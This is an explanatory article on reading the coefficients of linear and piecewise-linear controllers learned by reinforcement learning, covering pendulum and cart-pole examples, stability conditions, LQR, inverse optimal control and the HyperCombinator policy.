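# Reading the coefficients of linear controllers learned by reinforcement learning

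## What a linear controller is and what its coefficients say

A linear controller is a rule that sets each command to a machine, such as the torque of a motor, to a weighted sum of measured quantities plus a constant. Engineers have long used such rules to hold temperatures, speeds and angles steady, usually finding the weights by calculation or manual tuning. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the weights by trying actions and favouring whatever earns a higher score.

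Most controllers learned by reinforcement learning are neural networks with thousands of weights or more, and nobody can tell from the weights alone what such a network will do. A linear controller may have only a handful of weights, each multiplying a named quantity, such as a joint angle. A person can read from these weights which quantities increase an action, which decrease it, and by how much. The weights are easy to misread, though, because one weight supports several different claims about how much a quantity matters, and those claims can conflict.

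### State, action, reward and policy

The pendulum task in Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, is an example of a control problem. A rod hangs from a pivot, and the controller must bring it upright and hold it there. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, which together with the torque the controller applies determine how the rod moves next. The controller receives the state as three numbers, or features: the cosine of the angle, the sine of the angle, and the angular velocity, which ranges from −8 to 8 radians per second. Its action is a single number, a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres.

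After each action, the controller receives a reward of −(angle² + 0.1·speed² + 0.001·torque²), where the angle is measured from upright. The highest possible reward is zero, which it gets when the rod stands still at the top with the motor off. When the rod hangs motionless, the reward is about −9.9 per step. Full torque subtracts only 0.004, so the controller is barely penalized for running the motor at its limit. The total reward over one run of the task, or episode, is called the return, and a learning algorithm looks for the controller with the highest return.

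Reinforcement learning researchers call the rule that turns states into actions a policy, and control engineers call it a controller. The two words mean the same thing here. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) treated the field as optimal control for systems whose dynamics are not known in advance. He also noted that control theorists write x for the state and u for the action, while reinforcement learning researchers write s and a. Recht allows a policy to use the whole history of states and actions, but the linear controllers discussed here use only the current features.

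Controller and body form a closed loop. The torque changes the angle and the speed, and these set the next torque.

### The matrix W

With x for the list of features and a for the list of actions, a linear controller is

a = Wx + b,

where W is a table of coefficients and b is a list of constants, one per action. The pendulum has one motor, so its W has a single row. A leg with two motors makes a better illustration. The numbers below are invented, with angles in radians, speed in metres per second and torques in newton metres.

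| | Hip angle | Knee angle | Forward speed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip torque | −3.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Knee torque | 1.2 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives the full formula for one action, such as hip torque = −3.0·hip angle + 0.8·forward speed + 0.1. Each column contains one feature's direct effects on all the actions. When the hip angle increases, for example, hip torque falls and knee torque rises. A single entry links one feature to one action, so the 1.2 means that an extra radian at the hip adds 1.2 newton metres at the knee if the other features stay the same. The constant is the action when every feature is zero.

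The zero in the top row means that the knee angle has no direct effect on the hip torque. The knee angle can still affect the hip torque indirectly, because it affects the knee torque, which moves the leg and changes the hip angle a moment later.

The whole controller consists of eight numbers. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) gave this small size as one reason to call linear policies interpretable. They added that each coefficient quantifies one feature's influence, and that the same explanation holds for every input.

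### Sensitivity, contribution and standardised coefficient

Take a light pendulum that the controller keeps close to upright, and let the features be the angle itself, in radians, and the angular speed, in radians per second. Count torque as positive when it pushes against a positive lean. Suppose that training has produced

a = 2·angle + 0.5·speed.

The motor then behaves like a spring combined with a brake. Which feature matters more?

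Sensitivity is the change in the action per unit of a feature, with the others held fixed. In a linear controller it is the coefficient, since, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out, a linear model's coefficients are its partial derivatives. By this measure, angle ranks above angular velocity, 2 to 0.5. But this compares a change of one radian with a change of one radian per second, and a pendulum that stays near the top never leans a full radian, which is 57 degrees.

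A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its current value, so it changes from moment to moment. If the rod leans by 0.15 radians and is moving back towards upright at 1 radian per second, the angle contributes 0.3 and the speed contributes −0.5, for a total of −0.2. The controller is already slowing the rod's return, although the rod still leans, because the speed contribution outweighs the angle contribution. If the rod leans by the same amount but is barely moving, nearly all of the torque comes from the angle.

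*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which these two measures rank the features in opposite order. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. But if the investor began with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but the coefficients show what to change, while the contributions show where the present result came from.

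The labels "local" and "global" have been used in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues called sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", whereas *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficient the global attribution and the coefficient times the input the local one.

A feature's contribution also has to be measured from a baseline. Multiplying a coefficient by the raw value compares the present state with one in which the feature is zero, and zero can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a model that had gender among its inputs. Being male contributed nothing to a man's prediction when men were coded as 0, but contributed −10 in an equivalent model that coded men as 1. The usual fix is to measure from the feature's mean, which makes the contribution w·(x − mean). *A Unified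 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) derives the same formula for independent features from Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among players.

The mean can also be a poor reference, because the average state may be one that the system can never occupy. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for weather models, and the Gymnasium pendulum can have it too. If the rod spends equal time at all angles, the average cosine and sine are both zero, but no angle has those values. Contributions would then describe departures from a position that does not exist. If the rod stays near the top, the mean is a sensible reference.

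The standardised coefficient is the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation, so it gives the change in the action for a typical change in the feature. If the angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians and the speed has one of 2 radians per second, the standardised coefficients are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for angle and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for speed, both in newton metres. Speed now has the larger coefficient, by a factor of five, and most of the variation in the torque does come from speed.

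Much of the reversal comes from the units. One radian is 57.3 degrees, so switching from radians to degrees divides every coefficient by 57.3 and multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor.

| | Angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, in radians | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation, in radians | 0.1 | 2 |
| Coefficient, in degrees | 0.035 | 0.0087 |
| Standard deviation, in degrees | 5.7 | 115 |
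| Standardised coefficient, either way | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Converting only the angle to degrees, and leaving the speed in radians per second, gives raw coefficients of 0.035 and 0.5. The speed coefficient is now the larger one, although the controller sends exactly the same torques as before.

*Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a starker example from data on cars. Its formula for horsepower has coefficients of 2.466 for top speed in miles per hour, −13.13 for length in metres and 0.063 for engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Multiplying the magnitude of each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives typical effects of 68.4 horsepower for top speed, 5.8 for length and 91.8 for displacement. Ranking the features by typical effect therefore reverses their ranking by coefficient magnitude.

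Standardising also affects how the coefficients compare, because the standard deviation is a property of the data, not the controller. In Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, where a cart balances a pole, an episode ends once the pole leans by more than 0.2 radians. The angle's standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.2, and under a good controller it will be far smaller. A controller that holds the pole steadier therefore makes the angle look less important by this measure, even if the angle's coefficient is what keeps the pole steady. A standardised coefficient is only meaningful together with the runs used to compute the standard deviation.

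### When features move together

All of these measures treat features one at a time, but features are often correlated. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a wage model in which age and work experience rise together. When the model was refitted on different parts of the data, experience sometimes had a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and sometimes the reverse. Rousseeuw produced the effect deliberately by replacing two inputs of a credit model with their sum and their difference. The predictions stayed the same, but the two new terms were large and mostly cancelled each other, so either one would have looked decisive on its own.

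In the Gymnasium pendulum, the cosine and sine of the angle are exactly linked, so a small change in one always changes the other. Neither coefficient can therefore be read as the effect of changing its feature with the others held fixed. The sensitivity of the torque to the angle depends on both coefficients and equals (sine coefficient)·cos(angle) − (cosine coefficient)·sin(angle). This reduces to the sine coefficient when the rod is upright and depends only on the cosine coefficient when the rod is horizontal.

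### Saturation

A motor's output is limited but a weighted sum can be arbitrarily large, so many learned controllers pass the sum through a squashing function. This is commonly the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The action becomes a = tanh(z), where z is the weighted sum. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the action to a feature is the feature's coefficient times the slope of tanh at z, which is 1 − tanh²(z). This slope is 1 at z = 0, about 0.42 at z = 1, 0.07 at z = 2 and 0.01 at z = 3.

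Suppose the light pendulum's motor has a limit of 1 newton metre, and the rod leans by 0.1 radians while swinging outwards at 5.6 radians per second. The sum is 0.2 + 2.8 = 3, and the torque is 0.995. If the lean doubles to 0.2 radians, the torque rises by less than 0.002. The same extra lean would have added nearly 0.2 if the rod had started upright and at rest. The coefficient on lean is still 2, but it has almost no effect on the torque here because the action is saturated. In a controller that cuts the sum off at the limit, the slope beyond the limit is exactly zero.

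Sensitivity is a poor guide here because both features have sensitivities near zero, even though speed is clearly why the motor is at full power. Higgs and colleagues describe saturation as a vanishing gradient despite strong influence. As a remedy, they discuss integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the present state. From a baseline of zero, the average slope in the example is 0.33, which divides the torque of 0.995 into about 0.93 from speed and 0.07 from angle.

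Wabartha and Pineau took the simpler approach of interpreting the sum before tanh squashes it. This is reasonable for comparing features within one action, because tanh never reverses a sign and scales all of that action's coefficients by the same slope. Comparing coefficients between actions is less reliable, because one motor may be saturated while another is not, and equal coefficients for the two motors then have very different effects.

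### Piecewise-linear policies

A single set of coefficients is too rigid for many tasks. Near the top, a pendulum needs a torque that opposes its motion, but lower down, a weak motor has to push along with the motion to build up a swing. The coefficient of speed should therefore have opposite signs in the two regions, and a value in between would work poorly in both.

A piecewise-linear policy solves this by dividing the states into regions and giving each region its own linear controller:

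a = W₁x + b₁ in region 1, a = W₂x + b₂ in region 2, and so on up to region K.

Each of the K linear controllers is a sub-policy, and the selector determines which one applies. The points above about sensitivity, contribution and units hold within the region where one sub-policy applies, but they don't explain why the state fell in that region. A feature with a coefficient of zero in the active sub-policy can still have determined, through the selector, which sub-policy was active.

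Many ordinary neural networks are already piecewise linear. A network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, computes a weighted sum within each of a very large number of small regions. These sums are of little help to a reader because the coefficients change too often. Wabartha and Pineau found that even a small network went through about 950 different sets of coefficients in a run of 1,000 steps. The number of sub-policies has to be small for the coefficients to be worth studying, and their own design, the HyperCombinator, fixes a maximum, such as eight, before training.

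### Built-in and fitted interpretability

There are two ways to get a table of coefficients for a learned policy. One is to train a linear or piecewise-linear controller from the start, so that the coefficients are the controller. The other is to train a neural network and then fit a simpler model, a surrogate, to imitate its actions, as *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025), *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between policies that are interpretable as learned and policies converted afterwards. Some writers, including Higgs and colleagues, reserve "interpretability" for the first approach and "explainability" for the second, though usage varies.

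In a controller that is itself linear, a coefficient of 0.5 on speed means that the program multiplies the speed by 0.5. In a surrogate, the coefficient describes the imitation, and it applies to the network only as far as the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely its actions match the network's. The match can be good in common states and bad in rare ones. If the surrogate replaces the network and runs the machine by itself, its coefficients describe the controller exactly, but the return is then the surrogate's rather than the network's.

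According to *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020), training a readable policy directly also lets the algorithm search for the best policy of that form, whereas imitation only trains a policy to resemble one of another form. The paper acknowledges that a linear policy may be too limited to perform well.

### Why the features must mean something

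A coefficient gets its meaning from the feature it multiplies. "Two newton metres per radian of lean" is a statement about a pendulum because "lean" describes the pendulum's position. Wabartha and Pineau required interpretable features, remarking that an interpretable model is of limited use when its inputs are not interpretable, and they tested on simulated robots whose features are physical quantities.

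A linear controller's coefficients are easy to interpret only if each input always measures the same thing, and the pixels of a camera image do not. The pixel at row 40, column 62 may show the rod in one frame and the wall behind it in the next, so its coefficient does not correspond to any one thing in the world. The number of coefficients is a lesser problem, though even a 100 by 100 pixel image would require 10,000 per action. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* makes a similar distinction, noting that a fixed score per feature can make sense for a simple model with meaningful features, but that a given pixel can hardly be said to contribute in the same way every time.

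Features computed from the measured quantities, such as their squares, products or sine waves, fall between joint angles and pixels as inputs. A controller that is linear in these features can perform better than one that is linear in the measurements, but *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* warns that the transformation makes interpretation harder. Even the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, which are about as simple as such transformations get, have to be recombined to show how a change of angle affects the torque.

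## Balancing a pole on a cart with four coefficients

In the light pendulum, the motor turned the rod directly, so the coefficient on lean simply meant that the further the rod leaned, the more torque the motor applied against the lean. The coefficients for balancing a pole on a cart are harder to read because the motor pushes only the cart, and the cart's motion then moves the pole. Two of the controller's four coefficients have the opposite sign to the one most people would guess.

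### The equations of the cart and the pole

A cart of mass M rolls without friction on a level track. It carries a massless pole of length l, hinged at the base, with a mass m at the tip. The cart's position x, the pole's lean θ and the force F on the cart are all positive to the right, and θ is zero when the pole is upright. One dot over a letter means a rate of change, and two dots mean an acceleration.

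The pole holds up the weight mg at its tip. When it leans by a small angle θ, it also pushes the tip sideways with a force mgθ, and it pushes the cart the other way with an equal force. The cart therefore obeys

Mẍ = F − mgθ.

The tip's horizontal position is x + lθ, so its sideways acceleration ẍ + lθ̈ must equal gθ. Putting in the cart's acceleration gives

Mlθ̈ = (M + m)gθ − F.

A pole leaning to the right falls further right on its own, and pushing the cart to the right tips the pole to the left. The linear equations for this motion hold only when the pole is nearly upright, so a policy that must first swing the pole up needs different coefficients when the pole is lower.

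*The Acrobot and Cart-Pole* (Tedrake, 2009), a chapter of MIT course notes, derives the full equations for any angle. Near upright, they reduce to the two above after one change of sign, because Tedrake measures the angle counter-clockwise from the hanging position, so a lean to the left is positive. Rewriting a controller in that convention reverses the signs of both its angle coefficients but does not change how the cart moves.

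### Which signs keep the pole up

Let the controller be

F = k_x x + k_v ẋ + k_θ θ + k_ω θ̇,

where k_x multiplies the cart's position, k_v its velocity, k_θ the lean and k_ω the lean's rate of change. To find out whether the pole stays up, suppose that x and θ both vary in time as e^(st), with sizes X and Θ. The two equations become

(Ms² − k_v s − k_x)X = (k_ω s + k_θ − mg)Θ

(Mls² + k_ω s + k_θ − (M + m)g)Θ = −(k_v s + k_x)X.

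Eliminating X and Θ and dividing by M leaves a condition on s:

Ml s⁴ + (k_ω − k_v l)s³ + (k_θ − (M + m)g − k_x l)s² + k_v g s + k_x g = 0.

Each of the four roots s corresponds to a motion of the closed loop, which dies away if the root's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. The system is stable if all four real parts are negative. In that case the polynomial is a product of factors of the form s + a or s² + bs + c, with a, b and c all positive, so its coefficients must also be positive. Stability therefore requires k_x > 0, k_v > 0, k_ω > k_v l and k_θ > (M + m)g + k_x l.

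These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Stability also requires a₁a₂a₃ > a₄a₁² + a₀a₃², where a₄ to a₀ are the polynomial's coefficients from s⁴ down to the constant.

The conditions on k_θ and k_ω are intuitive, since the cart has to drive under a falling pole. The conditions on k_x and k_v are less intuitive, because the controller must push the cart further to the right when it is right of centre or already moving right.

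### Pushing the cart away from the centre

Take M = 1 kg, m = 0.1 kg, l = 1 m and g = 10 m/s², and place all four roots at −1, so that every disturbance fades within several seconds. The polynomial must then equal (s + 1)⁴ = s⁴ + 4s³ + 6s² + 4s + 1. Matching the terms gives 10k_x = 1, 10k_v = 4, k_ω − k_v = 4 and k_θ − 11 − k_x = 6, so the controller is

F = 0.1x + 0.4ẋ + 17.1θ + 4.4θ̇.

Suppose the cart starts 1 metre right of centre, at rest, with the pole upright. At first only the position term is active, and it pushes the cart to the right with 0.1 newtons. The cart moves out from under the pole, which begins to tip left. After about a quarter of a second, the two angle terms outweigh the position term and the force reverses. The cart turns round at 0.55 seconds, after moving only 5 millimetres farther from the centre. The pole's leftward lean peaks at 0.013 radians, or three quarters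 of a degree, while the cart moves left to stay under it. From 3 seconds on, the pole leans slightly right, which slows the cart, and after 10 seconds the cart is within a centimetre of the centre.

The position and velocity terms are easier to understand as a target for the pole. The same controller can take the form

F = 17.1(θ − θ*) + 4.4θ̇, with θ* = −(0.1x + 0.4ẋ)/17.1.

When the cart stands still 1 metre to the right, θ* is a third of a degree to the left. Lundberg and Roberge (2003), in *Classical Dual-Inverted-Pendulum Control*, explained the positive feedback as an offset, proportional to the cart's position, that is added to the angle measurement so that the pole always leans towards the centre of the track. They compared this to balancing a ruler on the hand, where the hand must first move sharply right to carry the ruler left.

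The sign of the position coefficient is easy to misread, even with the right equations. *Inverted Pendulum Modeling and Control* (2026), an online tutorial, uses the same linear equations and writes the controller as F = −Kx, where x is the whole state and K is the list of coefficients, which engineers call gains. Its position gain is negative, so when the cart is too far right, the position term pushes it further right. The tutorial's explanation, however, reads "if the cart is too far right, push it left". The cart does eventually move left, but the angle terms push it there in response to the pole's lean.

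A steady outside push makes the cart settle in the opposite direction, because the cart can rest only where the position term cancels the push. With a constant push of 0.1 newtons to the right, this cart settles 1 metre to the left. The same thing happens in *State-space design for the inverted pendulum* (1997), a tutorial from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan in which the cart should move to a new position 0.2 metres away. The first attempt adds the command to the force, and the cart moves the other way. The tutorial treats this as a steady-state error and corrects it by rescaling the command, but the underlying cause is the sign of the position coefficient.

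### Removing one coefficient at a time

The angle coefficient is 171 times the position coefficient. Part of this gap comes from the units, since 17.1 newtons per radian is 0.3 newtons per degree. The contributions to the force were much closer in the run that started 1 metre off centre, where the position term contributed up to 0.1 newtons and the angle term up to 0.22. Still, a reader who wanted a simpler controller might delete the two terms with small coefficients.

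The table shows what happens in the linear equations when one or two coefficients are set to zero and the others stay the same. The distances and speeds are for a cart that starts at rest in the centre with the pole leaning 0.1 radians to the right.

| Coefficient removed | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 | Pole returns to upright; cart stops 1.1 m to the right and stays there |
| Velocity | 0.4 | Cart and pole swing with a period of 16 s; the swings double every 12 s |
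| Position and velocity | 0.1 and 0.4 | Pole returns to upright; cart rolls away at 0.72 m/s |
| Angle | 17.1 | Pole falls; lean doubles about every 0.5 s |
| Angular velocity | 4.4 | Pole swings with a period of 2.5 s; the swings double every 1.3 s |

Without the position term, the controller's output doesn't depend on the cart's position, so the cart can come to rest anywhere. Without the velocity term, the system is unstable, even though that coefficient is 43 times smaller than the one on angle. The position term still tips the pole towards the centre and the cart follows, but nothing damps the motion, so the cart overshoots, and the delay while the pole tips makes each swing larger than the last.

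Removing both the cart position and cart velocity terms harms balance less than removing the velocity term alone. The velocity term is needed for balance only because the position term is there, so its importance can't be judged from its coefficient alone. Without both terms, the controller responds only to the pole, a common beginner's design. In the ENSTA Paris lecture *MIMO systems. Full state linear feedback controller. LQR*, Vanneaux used such a controller to show students a pole that stays upright while the cart's position goes to infinity.

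How harmful deleting a coefficient seems also depends on the length of the trial. A ten-second trial of the controller without velocity feedback would end before the first slow swing was complete, and a score that counted only the seconds the pole stayed up could fail to reflect the instability.

### The linear quadratic regulator

Placing the roots by hand is one way to choose the coefficients. The standard textbook alternative is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, which starts from a cost. For the cart, a simple version of the cost is the total over time of

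q_x x² + q_v ẋ² + q_θ θ² + q_ω θ̇² + rF²,

where the engineer sets the weights q and r. The q weights penalise being away from the upright, centred state, and r penalises force. In general the state penalty is xᵀQx, where Q is a table of weights that can also penalise products such as xθ.

For linear equations of motion and a cost of this kind, the best possible controller is linear. Recht explains that its coefficients come from solving a matrix equation, the Riccati equation. This equation contains both the cost weights and the equations of motion, so every coefficient depends on the physics of the cart and pole as well as on the cost.

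A small case shows how much. Penalise only the cart's distance from the centre and the force, with q_x = r = 1 and no penalty on the pole at all. For the cart above, the optimal controller is

F = 1.0x + 2.1ẋ + 32.9θ + 10.1θ̇.

All four coefficients have the signs that stability requires. The largest is on the pole's angle. The cost does not include this angle, but it still matters because the cart can reach the centre and stay there only if the pole stays up. Doubling the pole's length while keeping the same cost changes the coefficients to 1.0, 2.3, 38.5 and 16.8.

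Only the position coefficient stays the same, because for this cart it always equals √(q_x/r). Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan's tutorial ends with a weight of 5,000 on position, 100 on angle and 1 on force, which by this formula gives an outward push of about 71 newtons per metre. The tutorial finds these weights by trial and error, raising them until the cart settles in under two seconds and no further, to keep the control effort small. Recht describes this as normal practice, since engineers are usually given the dynamics but choose the cost function themselves and refine it until the behaviour meets their specifications.

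Tedrake writes that under LQR the state often has to move violently away from its target before reaching it, and he attributes this to zeros in the right half-plane. These are positive values of s at which a force growing as e^(st) can leave the chosen output unmoved. He reports one such zero for the cart-pole. This provides another check on the derivation, because the equations above also have exactly one when the output is the cart's position, at s = √(g/l), or 3.2 for the worked cart. Tedrake adds that LQR is optimal only for the linear equations, and that other methods can produce controllers that recover from larger disturbances.

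### Recovering the objective from the coefficients

If a cost function and a body determine the coefficients, someone who found a working controller could perhaps use its coefficients and the body to work out the cost function, and so what the controller was for. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied this inverse problem, asking which linear controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost function.

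Some controllers that balance the pole are not optimal for any choice of penalties on the state and the force. Kalman's criterion implies a test for machines with one motor, based on the sum of the squares of the four closed-loop roots. For an optimal controller, this sum must be at least as large as the same sum with the motor off. With the motor off, the worked cart has roots 0, 0, +√11 and −√11, whose squares add up to 22. The controller with all its roots at −1 has a sum of 4, so it cannot be optimal. It is too gentle, because catching a falling pole with the least total squared force means bringing it back as fast as it was falling. A slower return takes longer and also uses more force. If all four roots are equal, they must lie at −2.35 or further left to pass the test.

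The roots for that controller were chosen for convenience, without an objective in mind. The controller still minimises a cost if the cost may include products of state and force. One such cost is the square of F − 0.1x − 0.4ẋ − 17.1θ − 4.4θ̇, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever F is set by the controller's formula. Every linear controller minimises a cost built this way, so the cost gives no information beyond the coefficients.

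Controllers that pass Kalman's test have the opposite problem, since many costs fit them. The cart's Q has ten independent entries and r adds an eleventh, but there are only four coefficients to determine them. Multiplying all the weights by the same number obviously changes nothing. Less obviously, these two costs have exactly the same optimal controller, the one with coefficients 1.0, 2.1, 32.9 and 10.1:

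x² + F²

(x + 2θ + 0.632ẋ + 0.632θ̇)² + F²

(The rounded 0.632 stands for √0.4.) The first cost penalises only the cart's position. The second penalises a mixture in which a radian of lean counts twice as much as a metre of displacement. For any controller that brings the system to rest at the centre, the two totals differ by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so both costs rank all such controllers in the same order. Someone who knew the coefficients and the body exactly still could not tell which cost the designer had used.

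Recent work infers more by using more than one set of coefficients. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that end at a fixed time, where the optimal coefficients change as the end approaches. They aimed to recover the penalties on state, control and final state together, whereas earlier studies had mostly taken the control penalty as known. One of their two methods uses the whole history of the changing coefficients, and they established exactly when it gives a unique answer. The method assumes that the observed controller is optimal, which is not true of a policy that reinforcement learning has only partly trained. It also needs a history of changing coefficients, which a policy with one fixed table does not provide.

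The reward in many balancing tasks is also much less specific than a quadratic cost. In Gymnasium's *CartPole*, the agent gets one point for every step on which the pole is nearly upright and the cart is within bounds. All controllers that last the whole episode get the same return, whatever their coefficients, so a reader cannot predict from the reward which of them training will produce.

### Reading stability from recorded behaviour

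Since the coefficients have to be combined with the body before they mean much, another approach is to study the combined motion directly. This also works for policies that have no coefficient table. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, recorded trained agents at work and fitted a linear model to the recordings:

z_(t+1) = Az_t + Bu_t.

Here u is the action, and z contains the current state and several recent states. Including past states follows an idea from Koopman operator theory, which represents nonlinear motion as linear motion in a larger set of quantities. The coefficients in A and B predict the next state, whereas those of a linear controller set the next action.

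Redman reduced each fitted model to two numbers. The first is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A. Eigenvalues play the same role for motion in discrete steps as the roots s do for continuous motion. If the largest has a size below 1, every motion of the model dies away, and if its size is above 1, some motion grows. The second number is the rank of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], scaled so that 1 means fully controllable. Tedrake defines controllability as the ability to drive the system from any state to any other in finite time, and a system has this ability when the matrix has full rank.

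Each agent learned one of three Gymnasium tasks with one of two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or advantage actor-critic (A2C). For each algorithm and task, Redman trained 25 agents independently and sampled 100 new trials at each of several points in training. In *CartPole*, the PPO agents earned more reward than the A2C agents, and their largest eigenvalues were closer to 1, which Redman interprets as greater stability. Controllability rose with training under both algorithms.

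The A2C agents' reward hardly changed over the first 1,000 epochs of training, but late in that period their eigenvalues fell and their controllability rose. Redman took this as a sign of hidden improvement and trained A2C agents for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to climb soon after epoch 1,000 and had improved greatly by epoch 1,600. This is one algorithm on one task, so it is still unclear how often such changes would occur without a later improvement in reward.

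The meaning of the largest eigenvalue also depends on the task. In *LunarLander*, where an agent lands a spacecraft, the largest eigenvalue was smaller in better agents, and Redman again interprets this as stability. In *Acrobot*, where an agent swings a two-link arm until its free end passes a given height, the eigenvalue also fell as agents improved, but Redman interprets this as a move away from stability, towards the transient motion that throws the arm upwards. Controllability can also distinguish between agents that earn similar rewards, as the PPO and A2C agents did after 6,000 epochs of *Acrobot* despite having very different controllability scores.

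It is harder to say what A describes. The cart's physics is the same for every agent, so a perfect model of a truly linear cart would always have the same A. Redman attributes the differences to behaviour, since agents that act differently produce data from different parts of the nonlinear physics. The policy itself can also affect the fitted A. If an agent's action were exactly Kz, then A with B would fit the recordings no better than A + BK with no input, and no amount of data could separate the body from the controller. Redman's agents choose among a few fixed actions, partly at random, which makes the separation easier but does not guarantee it. The eigenvalues are therefore safer to use as a summary of how agent and body behave together than as a measurement of either one.

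## Swinging up a pole with eight linear sub-policies

The four coefficients that balance a pole work only while the pole is nearly upright. If the pole starts out hanging, the cart must first swing it up and then catch it at the top, and these two tasks need different coefficients. Wabartha and Pineau trained their piecewise-linear policy, the HyperCombinator, to do both with at most eight linear sub-policies, and then used the coefficients to explain what the cart does. Checking their explanation against the simple physics of a cart and pole shows that part of it is wrong.

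### What the cart must do at the bottom and at the top

The task comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies for testing reinforcement learning. mjlab's *Cartpole*, a tutorial that rebuilds the task, describes a 1-kilogram cart, pushed by a motor with up to 10 newtons of force, on a rail that extends 1.8 metres to either side of the centre. At full force the cart would travel from the centre to the end of the rail in about 0.6 seconds, so the motor has to push in short bursts that alternate in direction.

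The reward at each step is the product of four factors, which are highest when the pole is upright, the cart is centred, the force is small and the pole is turning slowly. Only the factor for the pole being upright can fall to zero. According to the comments in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.cartpole*, which implements another version of the task, a large force reduces the reward by a fifth and fast rotation reduces it by half. The reward does not include the cart's speed.

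Swinging the pole up means giving it energy. For a pole with all its mass m at the tip, a length l and a lean θ to the right of upright, the equation of motion at any angle is

lθ̈ = g sin θ − ẍ cos θ,

where ẍ is the cart's acceleration. The pole's energy, as seen from the cart, is ½ml²θ̇² + mgl cos θ. Differentiating this and putting in the equation of motion gives the rate at which the energy changes:

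−mlẍθ̇ cos θ.

Going from hanging at rest to upright at rest takes 2mgl, which is 2 joules for a 0.1-kilogram mass on a 1-metre pole.

While the tip is below the hinge, cos θ is negative, so the energy rises whenever ẍ has the same sign as θ̇. To add energy, the cart should accelerate right while the tip swings left, and left while it swings right. Once the tip is above the hinge, cos θ is positive and the same rule removes energy, which helps to catch the pole. A positive coefficient on angular velocity is therefore useful in both halves of the circle. For the pendulum with a motor at its pivot, the coefficient on speed had to change sign on the way up.

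For the cart, the coefficients that must change sign are those on its position and velocity. While the pole hangs, the cart is like a crane with a load, and a push to the left moves both left. Keeping the cart near the centre then takes negative coefficients, but once the pole is upright both coefficients must be positive, as the stability conditions showed. A single linear controller has the wrong signs in one phase or the other, and in that phase it tends to drive the cart towards the end of the rail.

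The pumping also has to stop in time, because a pole that reaches the top with much more energy than it needs swings over and falls down the other side. The energy depends on the square of the angular velocity, which a weighted sum of the features cannot compute. A selector can avoid computing the energy by switching sub-policies when the pole is high enough and slow enough to catch.

### From five features to one force

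The HyperCombinator receives five numbers: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, the cart's velocity, and the pole's angular velocity. It turns them into a force in four steps.

The selector is an ordinary neural network that takes the five features as input and outputs eight scores, one per sub-policy. For the Control Suite tasks, Wabartha and Pineau gave it three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, for a total of about 2.1 million weights. The eight sub-policies together have 40 coefficients and one constant.

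Next, the policy picks only the sub-policy with the highest score, so the selector outputs seven 0s and one 1.

That list then picks out one row from the table of coefficients. If the chosen row is number i, the policy computes

z = b + w_i · features,

where w_i holds the five coefficients of sub-policy i and b is the constant.

Finally, tanh squashes the sum to a value between −1 and 1, and the simulator multiplies the result by 10 newtons. A positive value pushes the cart to the right.

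The constant b has no index because all eight sub-policies share it. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that this limits flexibility, but they count it as a gain in interpretability because all the sub-policies give the same action when every feature is zero. That state never occurs in the cart-pole task, since the sine and cosine of an angle cannot both be zero. When the cart is centred and everything is at rest, the cosine is 1 if the pole is upright and −1 if it is hanging, so a sub-policy's sum is b plus or minus its cosine coefficient. Each sub-policy therefore has, in effect, its own constant, which differs between the top and the bottom. For example, if b is 0.1 and the cosine coefficient is 0.3, the sum is 0.4 at the top and −0.2 at the bottom.

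### Training a choice that has no slope

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result. This can't train a selector that uses only the highest-scoring sub-policy, because a tiny change in the scores almost never changes which score is highest. The slope of the action with respect to the scores is therefore zero nearly everywhere.

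The Gumbel-Softmax, combined with a straight-through estimator, works around the problem. A softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The action still uses only the top-scoring sub-policy, but the algorithm calculates the weight changes as if the action had been a blend of all the sub-policies in these proportions. The blend does have a slope. If a larger action would have been better, the update raises the scores of sub-policies whose sums are above the weighted average and lowers the others.

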